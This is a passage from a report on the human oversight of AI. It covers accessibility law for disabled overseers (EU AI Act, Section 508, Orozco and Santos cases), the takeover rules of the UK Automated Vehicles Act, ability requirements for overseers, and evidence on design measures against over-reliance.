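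Product liability gives providers another reason to make their tools accessible. Hogan Lovells points out that an inaccessible warning can be a safety problem as well as an obstacle to use, and that the EU's revised product liability law treats software as a product. Whichever reading of Article 16(l) is right, if a blind dispatcher missed an alert because her screen reader could not announce it and a patient was harmed, the patient's lawyers might argue that the console was defective.

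### The disability movement's warning

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no binding accessibility requirement. It only encouraged providers of lower-risk systems to include accessibility in voluntary codes of conduct. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), drafted with digital rights groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum objected that this fell short of the UN convention. It warned, for example, that a disabled passenger could be in great danger if the "human oversight system and interface" of a self-driving car is inaccessible.

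The passenger in this example relies on the interface for her own safety. A dispatcher or recruiter oversees a system on behalf of other people, so an inaccessible interface can harm both her career and the callers or applicants she is supposed to protect.

The European Disability Forum wanted binding accessibility requirements for AI systems at every risk level, covering the organisations that use them as well as the companies that develop them. Article 16(l) of the final Act covers only high-risk systems and binds only providers, and Article 26 does not add an accessibility duty for deployers. In its *AI Act agreement* statement, the Forum called the result a "partial victory".

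### When a public body buys the system

Public bodies in the EU have a separate duty when they buy something for people, including their own staff, to use. According to the summary in Recital 90 of the Accessibility Act, their technical specifications must take accessibility into account, except in duly justified cases. A public ambulance service that orders a new console should therefore include accessibility in its specifications, whichever reading of Article 16(l) is correct.

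A dispatcher may find this duty hard to enforce. The Accessibility Act's penalties do not apply to purchasing procedures, and the remedies in procurement law mainly serve companies that wanted the contract. The duty does not help the recruiter, because her employer is private.

### Reasonable accommodation

Employment law gives a disabled overseer a right against her employer, not the software company. Article 5 of Directive 2000/78/EC, the EU's law on equal treatment at work, requires employers to make the changes to a job or its tools that a disabled worker needs, known as reasonable accommodation, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Factors in judging the burden include the cost, the employer's size and resources, and whether public funding is available.

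An employer can also accommodate an overseer without changing the technology, by adjusting working hours or sharing out tasks differently. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that shorter hours can be a reasonable accommodation. An overseer with multiple sclerosis could ask for shorter shifts on this basis.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats refusing reasonable accommodation as discrimination. The EU and all its member states are parties to the convention, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. The UN committee that monitors the convention explained in 2014 that states owe accessibility to groups of people before anyone asks for it, while the duty to accommodate an individual begins when that person needs the change.

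In the United States, Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments, and private employers with at least 15 employees, to accommodate the known limitations of a disabled employee or applicant unless this would cause "undue hardship". The Employer Handbook's *If Free Help Was Available and You Turned It Down* (2026) describes a case about screen-reading software. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA, a beverage company hired a blind customer service worker who asked for the software. The company tested two products, decided they were incompatible with its systems, turned down free help from a state agency and dismissed him. The company settled the case for $270,000.

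These laws usually help one worker at a time, often after the employer has bought the system. Suppose the retail chain signs a three-year contract for the ranking tool and hires a blind recruiter six months later. The chain can buy her a screen reader within days, but it cannot label the table cells in the provider's software. The provider has no duty to her under employment law and may refuse to label them or charge a lot to do it. The chain could have avoided the problem by requiring an accessible tool in the contract.

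The recruiter also has to tell her employer about her disability, and some workers prefer not to. An employer that agrees to an accommodation may later try to withdraw it. *Ranking Member Takano & Democratic Colleagues Demand VA Provide Reasonable Accommodations* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs Democrats, September 2026) cited reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had ended virtually all accommodations for its disabled employees, and demanded an explanation.

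### Section 508 and federal employees

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act also makes an employer consider accessibility before anyone asks, but it applies only to the federal government. It covers technology that agencies develop, buy, maintain or use. Disabled employees' access to information must be "comparable" to that of their colleagues, unless this would impose an undue burden.

In *Orozco v. Garland* (2023), Judge Millett traces the law to 1986, when a Senate report found that cheap or free changes to ordinary software could let a much larger share of disabled people use it. Congress strengthened the law in 1992 and 1998. The 1998 version also lets people enforce it, first by filing a complaint with the agency and then by going to court.

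The VA audit followed a warning that the department was neglecting this duty. According to *Letter to VA on Section 508* (Gillibrand and Valadao, 2025), Senate staff had reported in 2022 that the department did not consistently make its technology accessible. Two blind federal employees have asked the courts to enforce the law.

### Orozco's case against the FBI

Jahinnslerth Orozco, who is blind and uses a screen reader, joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in 2012. He alleges that much of the software analysts there use every day does not work with his screen reader. In April 2019 he filed a complaint under Section 508. The FBI treated it as an employment discrimination complaint and dismissed it, although he had pointed out that the law requires a different procedure. He sued in November 2019.

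A district judge dismissed the case in October 2021 because he thought Section 508 gave Orozco no right to sue. The section borrows its remedies from a provision about discrimination connected with federal funding, and the FBI isn't funding anyone when it buys software for its staff. The appeals court reversed him on 17 February 2023. Millett held that Congress had borrowed the remedies without the limits on who may use them, since Section 508 offers them to "any individual with a disability" who files a complaint. The government's lawyer had conceded that the government's interpretation left no group with a clear right to sue.

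The appeals court decided only that Orozco could ask for a declaration or an order to fix the software. When the case returned to the lower court, the government argued that Section 508 did not apply to four of the systems, because it exempts "national security systems":

- Sentinel, for managing case files and processing leads;
- Palantir software, for searching and connecting intelligence from different sources;
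- Global Mission Analytics, for searching the FBI's own and outside intelligence;
- software that lets analysts look at outside data without revealing that they are from the FBI.

On 4 March 2025, Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the claims about all four systems in *Orozco v. Bondi*. She relied on statements from FBI officials who had classified them as national security systems, and on the courts' custom of deferring to the government on such matters. Orozco said that his work did not involve national security and that he routinely used the systems to read unclassified information, but the exemption depends on the type of system, not on who uses it.

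The definition also includes systems that involve the "command and control of military forces" and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. A targeting system such as Maven, also built by Palantir, would almost certainly be exempt. Military officials defend such systems by saying that a human makes the final decision, but Section 508 does not require that person's screen to be accessible.

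The exemption for national security systems appears only in Section 508, so Section 501 of the same Act still requires federal agencies to accommodate disabled employees. A blind civilian analyst can still ask for help with an exempt system. Section 501 does not protect uniformed members of the armed forces, who may be the ones reviewing targets.

After settlement talks with the government failed, Orozco asked to change his claims. In a second ruling in *Orozco v. Bondi* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 26 March 2026), AliKhan refused to let him add iDATA, a tool for tagging documents and work assignments. Orozco argued that the FBI could make iDATA accessible without affecting national security. She replied that Congress had exempted every national security system, whether or not making it accessible would cause any danger. She also denied his request for compensation.

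The ruling let Orozco continue with his claims about mobile apps and a program that staff use for tasks such as travel requests and expenses. More than six years after he sued, he could no longer ask the court for access to the systems in which analysts search and connect intelligence.

### Santos's case against the Department of Veterans Affairs

Laurette Santos, a blind social worker, coordinates services for visually impaired veterans at a VA site in Oregon. Her case began as *Santos v. McDonough* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and became *Santos v. Collins* when the head of the VA changed. The court has not yet tested her account at trial.

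Santos says that the department's old health-record system worked with her screen reader, so she could make referrals, approve orders and update records with little help. In June 2022 her workplace switched to a new system from Cerner, now part of Oracle, that did not work with the screen reader. By her account, the department knew about the problem by October 2019, and its own audits had confirmed it. The contract required Cerner to make the system accessible, but the department introduced it before Cerner had done so.

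Santos asked for a system that worked with her screen reader. The department instead gave her limited use of the old system and had sighted colleagues do the rest. She says this left her unable to do essential parts of her job independently or handle anything like her former workload. An EEOC administrative judge found too little evidence of discrimination, and she sued in June 2024.

The department argued that Oracle was responsible for the delay and that Congress had left the department no practical choice of system by requiring its health records to work with those of the Department of Defense. On 10 July 2025, Judge John Bates rejected both arguments and let most of the case proceed. "VA cannot use a contract to hide from its statutory obligations," he wrote. He also found nothing in Congress's instructions that required an inaccessible system. The same reasoning would apply to an agency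 that bought an inaccessible AI tool and relied on the vendor's promise to fix it later.

The department may still win by proving that an exception applies. Under the rules that implement Section 508, an agency need not fully comply if doing so would be an undue burden or would fundamentally alter the technology. If no fully accessible product is on the market, the agency may buy the one that best meets the standards. In each case it must give its reasons in writing and provide disabled employees with another way to get the information. Bates held that whether an exception applies depends on evidence and must be decided at a later stage.

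The parties also disagree about whether the problem still exists. The department said that an update in March 2025 had made the system fully compatible with Santos's screen reader. Santos replied that many functions still did not work and that nobody had contacted her about the update. Bates let Santos's request for an order proceed because the department had not shown that the system she used was fixed.

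Bates and AliKhan, who sit on the same court, disagree about whether employees can claim compensation under Section 508. Bates held that they can. AliKhan later held that an older appeals court decision prevents this, though she acknowledged some tension between the precedents. Until the appeals court settles the question, federal employees in Washington cannot be sure of compensation under Section 508 for years of work with unusable software. Section 501 allows compensation if an agency has refused a reasonable accommodation.

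Bates also treated Santos's two claims as separate. The Section 508 claim concerns the department's decision to buy and introduce an inaccessible system, while the Section 501 claim concerns its failure to accommodate Santos afterwards. The department said it had accommodated her by providing a full-time sighted assistant. Bates pointed out that, under the regulations, a reader "may" be a reasonable accommodation, so whether the assistant was one depends on the circumstances.

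A blind person who oversees AI would face the same risk with a human assistant as with a chatbot. An assistant who decided which cases were important enough to mention would be doing part of the oversight, perhaps without the training or authority for it.

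## When may an overseer be required to have particular abilities?

An employer does not have to appoint someone who can't do the job even with accommodation. But it is often unclear which abilities a job needs. Suppose a gas company uses an AI system to adjust the pressure in its pipes, and one operator oversees it at night. If the pressure climbs too high, a siren sounds and a red light flashes on a panel across the control room. The operator then has 60 seconds to reach the panel and close the correct valve.

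A deaf operator may miss the siren, one with a colour-vision deficiency may misread the panel, and one who walks with crutches may arrive too late. If the valve stays open, people living near the pipe could die. The company therefore has a serious reason to ask for normal hearing, normal colour vision and the ability to run, but each requirement also excludes disabled people from the job.

### Function and means

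The operator's function is to notice a dangerous rise in pressure and stop it within a minute. Hearing a siren, seeing a red light and running to a panel are the means the company chose when it equipped the room. A vibrating wristband could replace the siren, a pipe number in large print could replace the colour, and a button on the desk could replace the run. The operator would still have to be awake, understand the reading and decide quickly.

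Some functions can currently be performed in only one way. A person who takes over driving a car has to see the road, because no product on the market gives a blind driver the same information fast enough. An alternative may also be less reliable than the usual method. A wristband doesn't help if the operator has left it on its charger, so the company would need a second signal, such as a flashing light on the desk.

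### A law that expects different overseers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies this distinction. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". Some of these vehicles will still need a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. Her main task as an overseer is to respond to a transition demand, which is the vehicle's request that she take control within a set time.

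The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that she must stay awake but need not watch the road. She may use the car's built-in screen for other things, though not her phone. The law therefore does not rely on the constant attention that failed in the Tempe crash.

Section 7(3) tells the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to set requirements for these demands. So far as reasonably practicable, they must be designed to secure that:

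- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, "having regard in particular to users-in-charge with disabilities";
- the transition period is long enough for her to prepare and take control;
- the vehicle keeps driving itself safely and legally during that period;
- the vehicle signals again when the period ends;
- the vehicle deals safely with the situation if she doesn't take over.

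Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent wording on perception or time. The last item on the British list may protect the most people, because it also covers a user who has fainted or fallen asleep. But the words "reasonably practicable" allow exceptions, and the duty binds the minister rather than the carmaker.

The idea came from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reform in Great Britain. They noted that one person in six has a hearing impairment, which doesn't interfere with driving a car. They therefore wanted a signal, such as a vibration, that would reach somebody who cannot hear and is not looking at the dashboard. They wrote that it would be "perverse" if fewer people could use automated cars than ordinary ones.

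In their *Response to the Law Commissions' Consultation Paper*, Ramchurn, McAuley and colleagues added that signals through several senses help all users. According to the Law Commissions' 2021 summary, also called *Automated Vehicles*, other respondents raised the needs of people with arthritis, people with adapted steering and people who drive from their own wheelchairs. A driver who sits in her own wheelchair would not feel a vibrating car seat. Parliament's wording covers her better than a list of signals would, because it specifies that she must be able to perceive the demand but not how the demand is made.

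French law, by contrast, requires the user of a partially automated vehicle to make way for emergency vehicles even if the car has issued no transition demand. The Law Commissions said this rule seems to assume she will hear the siren, which she may not if she is deaf or playing loud music. They also considered a German rule that drivers must take over when "obvious circumstances" show that they should. They concluded that users should have to respond only to a transition demand.

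A user who misses a demand to take over becomes legally responsible for how the car drives when the transition period ends, even if she has not touched the wheel. The Department for Transport describes a limited exception for offences that occur because the vehicle failed to deal safely with her lack of response. A deaf user who cannot perceive the demand could therefore face prosecution as well as injury.

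### The dispute over ten seconds

The best-known figure for the transition period is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", typically by stopping. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

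Many people who responded to the Law Commissions doubted that ten seconds was enough. Some questioned whether anyone could safely take over a moving car without far more warning, while others wanted shorter periods in emergencies. A research review for the Department for Transport cited literature describing ten seconds as adequate, but it found no single accepted takeover time. Takeover times varied with the traffic, the warning, what the person had been doing, and the person's age, experience and skill. The Law Commissions declined to choose a number of seconds.

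People vary widely in how quickly they resume control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest might have been quicker if they had faced a hazard, so the study does not show that anybody needs 25 seconds. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people did take over sooner when the situation was urgent. People also responded faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, which supports the Law Commissions' case for signals through several senses.

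Studies conflict on whether older drivers are slower to take over from an automated car. Moritz Körber and colleagues reported in 2016 that drivers aged 60 to 79 took over about as quickly as drivers under 30, though they braked more often and harder. In 2018 Shuo Li and colleagues found that older drivers were slower, and that bad weather also slowed takeovers. Both results could be right because the scenarios differed, but they give a regulator little reason to set the takeover period by age alone. Speed is also an incomplete measure, because a driver can grab the wheel before she understands the traffic around her.

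The average takeover time is not enough to determine the minimum. If the average is four seconds but one driver in 20 can need 12, a ten-second minimum will sometimes be too short for that driver. Section 7(3)(b) requires enough time for "the user-in-charge", which could mean the particular person in the seat. The minister could also read it as a typical user, since only the clause on perception expressly mentions disability.

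A driver with arthritis could choose a longer time to take over before she sets off, but the car can give her that time only if it detects early enough that she will have to drive. UN Regulation No. 157 distinguishes planned events, such as reaching a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as a load falling from a truck. The car could warn her minutes before the exit, but if a load falls, safety depends more on what the car does by itself.

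A newer UN regulation leaves the length of the transition period to carmakers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the regulation in June. According to the Department for Transport, the draft set no minimum transition period and left the manufacturer to justify one in its safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A manufacturer that tested only young, non-disabled drivers could justify a period that suits only such drivers, unless the authority asks who took part in the tests.

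### Which parts of the British law apply

Drivers cannot rely on section 7 yet. In May 2026 the official text still marked all of Part 1, including section 7, as "prospective", meaning not in force. The minister also cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government's June 2026 consultation on that statement, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says the principles do not cover the handover to a user-in-charge, and leaves this to the wider rules.

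Those wider rules are still undecided. The Department for Transport asked the public whether to set a minimum period, how long it should be, and whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user. It also asked whether different makes of car should use the same kind of signal. Answers were due by 5 March 2026, and the government had not responded by 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The parts of the Act that have taken effect deal with other matters, such as permits for automated taxi and bus services.

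### The threshold moves to the licence

Section 7 protects anyone who might legally be in charge, which means only people who are licensed and fit to drive. The National Transport Commission's *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System* explains that Australian ministers have also decided to require users of comparable vehicles to hold an appropriate licence. The ability requirement therefore remains, but it is now part of the licensing rules. Section 7 benefits deaf people, who can hold a British car licence, but carmakers need not consider blind people, who cannot hold one.

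Blind people are excluded because a person who feels the seat vibrate must then drive. The case for excluding other groups is less clear. Deaf people who want to drive buses or lorries must declare their deafness to the licensing agency, which can apply stricter medical rules to them. If it refuses a licence, the applicant cannot argue under section 7 that a vibrating signal would have been enough.

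Section 7 also does not cover staff who oversee driverless vehicles from an office. The Department for Transport asked what health assessments remote assistants should have to pass, what hours they should work and how many vehicles each should support. It also said their tasks, such as identifying an object for the car, should not be safety-critical. If a regulator copied the medical rules for drivers, a woman who had lost her licence after a seizure would be barred from the job, even though it involves no driving.

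### What the law allows an employer to demand

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who can perform a job's "essential functions", meaning its fundamental duties, with or without reasonable accommodation. The relevant evidence includes the employer's judgement, the written job description, the time spent on a duty and the consequences if nobody performs it. Closing the gas valve could therefore be essential even if the operator does it only once a year.

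If a job standard screens out disabled people, the employer must show that the standard is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that reasonable accommodation would not solve the problem. The employer may also turn away someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that accommodation cannot sufficiently reduce. Federal rules require the employer to assess the individual, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence, and to consider how long the risk would last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm is.

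In *Bates v. United Parcel Service* (2007), a delivery company required drivers of its smaller vans to pass a hearing test that federal law imposed only for heavier vehicles. An appeals court held that the company had to justify the test for the smaller vans, and that it could use the federal rule as evidence but not as a complete defense. The court also said that judges should weigh the size of the possible harm as well as its probability, which helps an employer whose overseers guard against rare disasters.

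In EU law, Article 4(1) of Directive 2000/78/EC lets an employer require a characteristic related to disability if it is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", the aim is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. Article 2(5) separately preserves measures in national law that are necessary for purposes such as public security and the protection of health. A company can rely on Article 2(5) for its own fitness rule only if national law provides for that rule.

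The EU's Court of Justice applied these provisions in *Tartu Vangla* (2021). An Estonian prison had dismissed an officer with more than 14 years' service because his hearing fell below a national minimum. Estonia let officers wear glasses for the eyesight test but not hearing aids for the hearing test. The court accepted that a prison officer may need to hear well, but ruled that the law could not bar this officer without allowing a check of whether he could do the work, with accommodation if necessary.

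Courts have more readily accepted fixed standards for driving heavy vehicles. In *Glatzel* (2014), the Court of Justice upheld an EU rule that denied a lorry licence to a man with very weak sight in one eye and good sight in the other. In *Albertson's v. Kirkingburg* (1999), the US Supreme Court let a company dismiss a truck driver with a similar impairment because he did not meet the federal vision standard, even though the government could waive it. The company did not have to prove that the standard was necessary in his case.

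An overseer's chances of successfully challenging an ability requirement may therefore depend on who set it. In the United States, a deaf operator in a gas control room will find it harder to challenge a hearing threshold set by a safety regulator than one set by her employer. In the EU, *Tartu Vangla* suggests that even an official threshold for employment may have to allow for individual assessment of whether a person can do the job.

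### The night operator and the loan reviewer

The gas operator's job contrasts with that of a bank employee who reviews loan files scored by an AI system. He works in the daytime and has until the next afternoon to confirm or override each score. The bank asks that he have good eyesight and review 12 files an hour.

| Requirement | Function | Can the employer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: normal hearing | Notice the alarm | Probably not, if tests show that other signals work |
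| Operator: normal colour vision | Identify the pipe | Probably not, if the panel can show a number |
| Operator: able to run | Close the valve in time | Only if a control at the desk is impossible or too costly |
| Operator: able to stay awake and conscious | Respond at any moment | Often, after assessing the individual |
| Reviewer: good eyesight | Understand the file | Probably not, if a screen reader can read it |
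| Reviewer: 12 files an hour | Finish the work | Perhaps, once he has tools that work |

The loan reviewer's case is easier because a ten-minute delay endangers nobody, and it is hard to imagine him posing a direct threat to health or safety. If he is blind and a few files contain scanned signatures that must be compared by eye, a colleague could compare them in exchange for other work. But if comparing signatures is most of the job, US law does not require the bank to give that work to somebody else. The bank also generally does not have to lower a production quota that it applies to everyone, though it may have to provide equipment that lets him meet it.

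Consciousness is the hardest requirement for the gas company to assess. Suppose an operator with epilepsy has one seizure a month at work and cannot respond for ten minutes. If she works 20 eight-hour shifts a month, that is about 0.1% of her working time. If every operator also leaves the room for ten minutes a shift with no one to take over, the alarm is unattended for another 200 minutes a month, or about 2% of the time.

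The comparison assumes that alarms and seizures occur independently. They may not, because night work often causes lack of sleep, which can trigger seizures. A seizure also endangers the operator herself if she is alone. Even so, judging by the figures, the company should probably first ask why the safety of a whole district depends on one person never being absent for ten minutes.

A second operator would cover both the breaks and the seizures. So would a valve that closes automatically when nobody responds within 60 seconds, similar to the approach in section 7(3)(e) for cars. With automatic closure, though, a false alarm could leave homes without heating. If the company can't afford either remedy, its case for excluding her is much stronger.

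### Uniform standards or individual assessment

A safety regulator can defend a uniform standard by arguing that emergencies are too rare for a work record to prove much. If a serious alarm occurs once a year, an operator who would miss one in five still has about a 33% chance of a perfect record after five years. A fixed threshold is also quick to check, and a manager short of night-shift staff cannot easily justify ignoring it. The people living beside the pipe, who never agreed to an experiment, can know in advance what the company requires of its operators.

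Disability-rights advocates reply that a hearing threshold doesn't show whether an operator will notice an alarm. Group averages hide individuals who perform well, particularly with tools they have used for years. Advocates therefore favour assessing each person at the actual workstation, with her assistive technology and a sensible division of tasks. A medical certificate can also falsely reassure, since it doesn't show whether someone will pay attention.

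The two positions are closer than they seem if the standard describes what the operator must do. The gas company can require every operator to notice an alarm and close the valve within 60 seconds, day or night, and let each operator show that she can do this with her own equipment. Everyone then meets the same standard, and the residents stay protected. An employer can test this with unannounced drills, in which a deaf operator with a wristband may well respond faster than a hearing colleague.

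An employer cannot use drills to detect a sudden loss of consciousness that happens a few times a year. It has to rely on medical history and studies of people with the same condition, so a general medical standard is easier to defend for this risk than for sight or hearing. The standard still needs to distinguish an operator who had a seizure last month from one who has had none for ten years.

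## Which changes make oversight work for the people who do it?

The gas company could gain more from a second operator or an automatic valve than from searching for someone whose attention never lapses. Similar remedies exist for most weaknesses in oversight. Researchers have tested some of them well, though mostly in work other than overseeing AI, and nearly all take time, cost money or create a new problem.

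### Shorter watches and rotation

Aviation regulators limit how long people may keep watch, rather than leaving this to employers. EU security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen. British air traffic controllers must have breaks totalling at least 30 minutes in any two hours of duty. In the United States, a crew of two airline pilots may fly for at most nine hours, or eight if they start late in the evening or at night.

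Under the 20-minute rule, an airport needs three screeners to keep two machines running. This costs less if the third screener can search bags while the other two watch the screens, and an employer could rotate overseers of AI between tasks in the same way.

The evidence for such limits is weaker than their use in aviation suggests. Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break. But in 2020, Daniela Buser and colleagues had professional screeners inspect images for an hour and found no clear drop in detection, with or without breaks.

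In 2016 Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported a much larger trial in English breast screening, where two readers usually examine a batch of mammograms in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers are at their worst on the same women. The trial compared this practice with having the second reader use a different order. Among about 1.2 million women, the readers found cancer in 0.88% with different orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

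A strict time limit is easier to justify for someone who watches a live system, where a sign of trouble may disappear, than for someone who reads mammograms or job applications. But rotation can do harm in live monitoring, because a relief operator who arrives while gas pressure is rising doesn't yet know what has happened.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

To reduce over-reliance, designers can slow people down with a step that makes them think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. For example, a recruiter might have to rate an applicant before seeing an AI tool's score, click to see the score, or wait half a minute for it.

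*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment with all three versions. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI answer and explanation at once | AI answer after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
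| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people with a forcing step chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the others, so they may also have rejected some good advice. The three versions worked about equally well.

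An overseer who judges before seeing the AI's assessment can still abandon a sound judgement later. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In one case, where the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had.

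The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. At this step, 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's answer. Another 67 chose "medium", which matched neither the AI nor the witnesses. An employer that asks a recruiter to judge first could therefore keep her first rating and have a colleague review cases in which she changed it to be closer to the software's.

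Professionals may hold on to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in animal X-rays. Some recorded their findings before they saw the AI's, and they changed only 70 of 10,560 afterwards. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were right more often than those who did not judge first when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%), but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The group was small, so these differences are uncertain. Judging first did not take longer.

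Judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis can be a disadvantage when the AI is very accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a chatbot. Physicians who judged first averaged 75% before they saw the chatbot's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who could use the chatbot from the start averaged 85%. Both ways of using it helped, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who judged first scored 8.9 percentage points lower than the others.

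The physicians who judged the case before using the chatbot then pasted in both the case and their answers. The chatbot's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs that it did not. A recruiter who wants a second opinion should therefore not enter her own rating into the software until it has produced a score.

### Who benefits from the extra steps

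*To Trust or to Think* also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, participants who scored high on this measure identified both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement 2% of the time without a forcing step and 11% with one. For the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of identifying the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing steps help one group more depends on which task is measured.

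Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking also liked and trusted them less, although they had gained the most. In general, people caught the AI's errors best with the designs they liked least, so a company that chose its interface by a satisfaction survey might remove the steps that helped people catch errors. Extra steps also take longer for someone who uses a screen reader or a switch device, so a designer should test the steps with those tools.

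Forcing steps don't always work. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists them among the few measures that improve how people use AI advice. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Again, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less were particularly unlikely to benefit.

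Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that the overseer has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with people who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They followed fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked even better. These tasks may favour full explanations because the answers are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five other studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

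Designers could also require the extra step only when it is most useful. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when the software forced them to look closely at its advice only while their trust in it was high. An employer would need a way to measure that trust during ordinary work.

A cheaper change is to make correcting the system as easy as accepting its answer. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An employer adds this kind of effort when it requires a written reason for every override. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the recruiter accepted the score.

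### Sending people only some of the cases

An overseer who cannot check everything can concentrate on cases where the software is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. The best evidence again comes from breast screening. For one group in a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used software to estimate each woman's risk from her mammogram. One radiologist read most of these images, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each image.

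The new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Later results showed that no more cancers appeared between screenings than with double reading. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the results can't be attributed entirely to the way it distributed the work. A person still looked at every woman's images, which gave some protection if the software was confidently wrong.

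Many organisations would like to go further and have nobody check the high-confidence cases. Suppose the ranking tool scores 600 applicants a day, 30 of them wrongly, and sends the recruiter the 60 scores with the lowest confidence. If 20 of the wrong scores are among those 60, she can correct them, but she will never see the other ten, however careful she is.

She can find out whether such errors exist by also checking 12 of the 540 confident scores each day, chosen at random. If she recognises every error she sees, she has about a 20% chance of finding one on a given day and about a 99% chance over 20 working days. The sample will miss most of the applicants affected, but it can show that the tool's confidence is unreliable.

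Selecting cases by their stakes avoids this dependence on confidence. The ambulance service could require a dispatcher's agreement before any caller with chest pain moves down the queue, even if the software's confidence score is very high. But nobody would then see small errors, which can add up when they affect the same group of people every time.

Showing how uncertain the software is may achieve less than sending uncertain cases to a person. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that displaying uncertainty had no effect on how appropriately people relied on the AI. The recruiter may ignore a "62% confident" label on a screen full of scores, but she has to deal with a case in her queue.

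### Smaller caseloads and fewer alarms

One precedent for a cap on cases is the limit of 100 slides a day for technicians who screen cervical smears. The evidence that such caps help is better in nursing. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland limited many public hospital wards to four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals under this rule with 28 others. Patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% at the hospitals under the rule but did not fall at the others. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice the cost of the extra nurses.

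Nurses do far more than monitor patients, so an employer can't expect the same benefit from a cap on AI reviews. More time may also improve decisions without preventing every wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that time pressure led to larger errors when pathology experts accepted wrong advice, but did not make them accept it more often. A cap also needs to account for the size of each case, or an organisation could comply by giving its overseer fewer but much longer cases.

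Removing useless alarms can be cheaper than hiring people. On one heart ward at Boston Medical Center, monitors sounded about 87,800 alarms a week. Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that many were warnings that stopped by themselves, so nurses had learned to ignore them. The hospital adjusted the heart-rate limits, silenced warnings that needed no action and turned others into alarms that a nurse had to answer in person.

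The weekly number of warnings fell by 89%, to about 10,000. The hospital reported no harm from missed events and needed no new equipment. Emergency calls for resuscitation halved, but the trial was short, covered one ward and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the change caused this. Wider limits can also prevent a warning that a patient needed, so a hospital has to keep checking the events that no longer trigger one.

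### Second readers, practice and mixed teams

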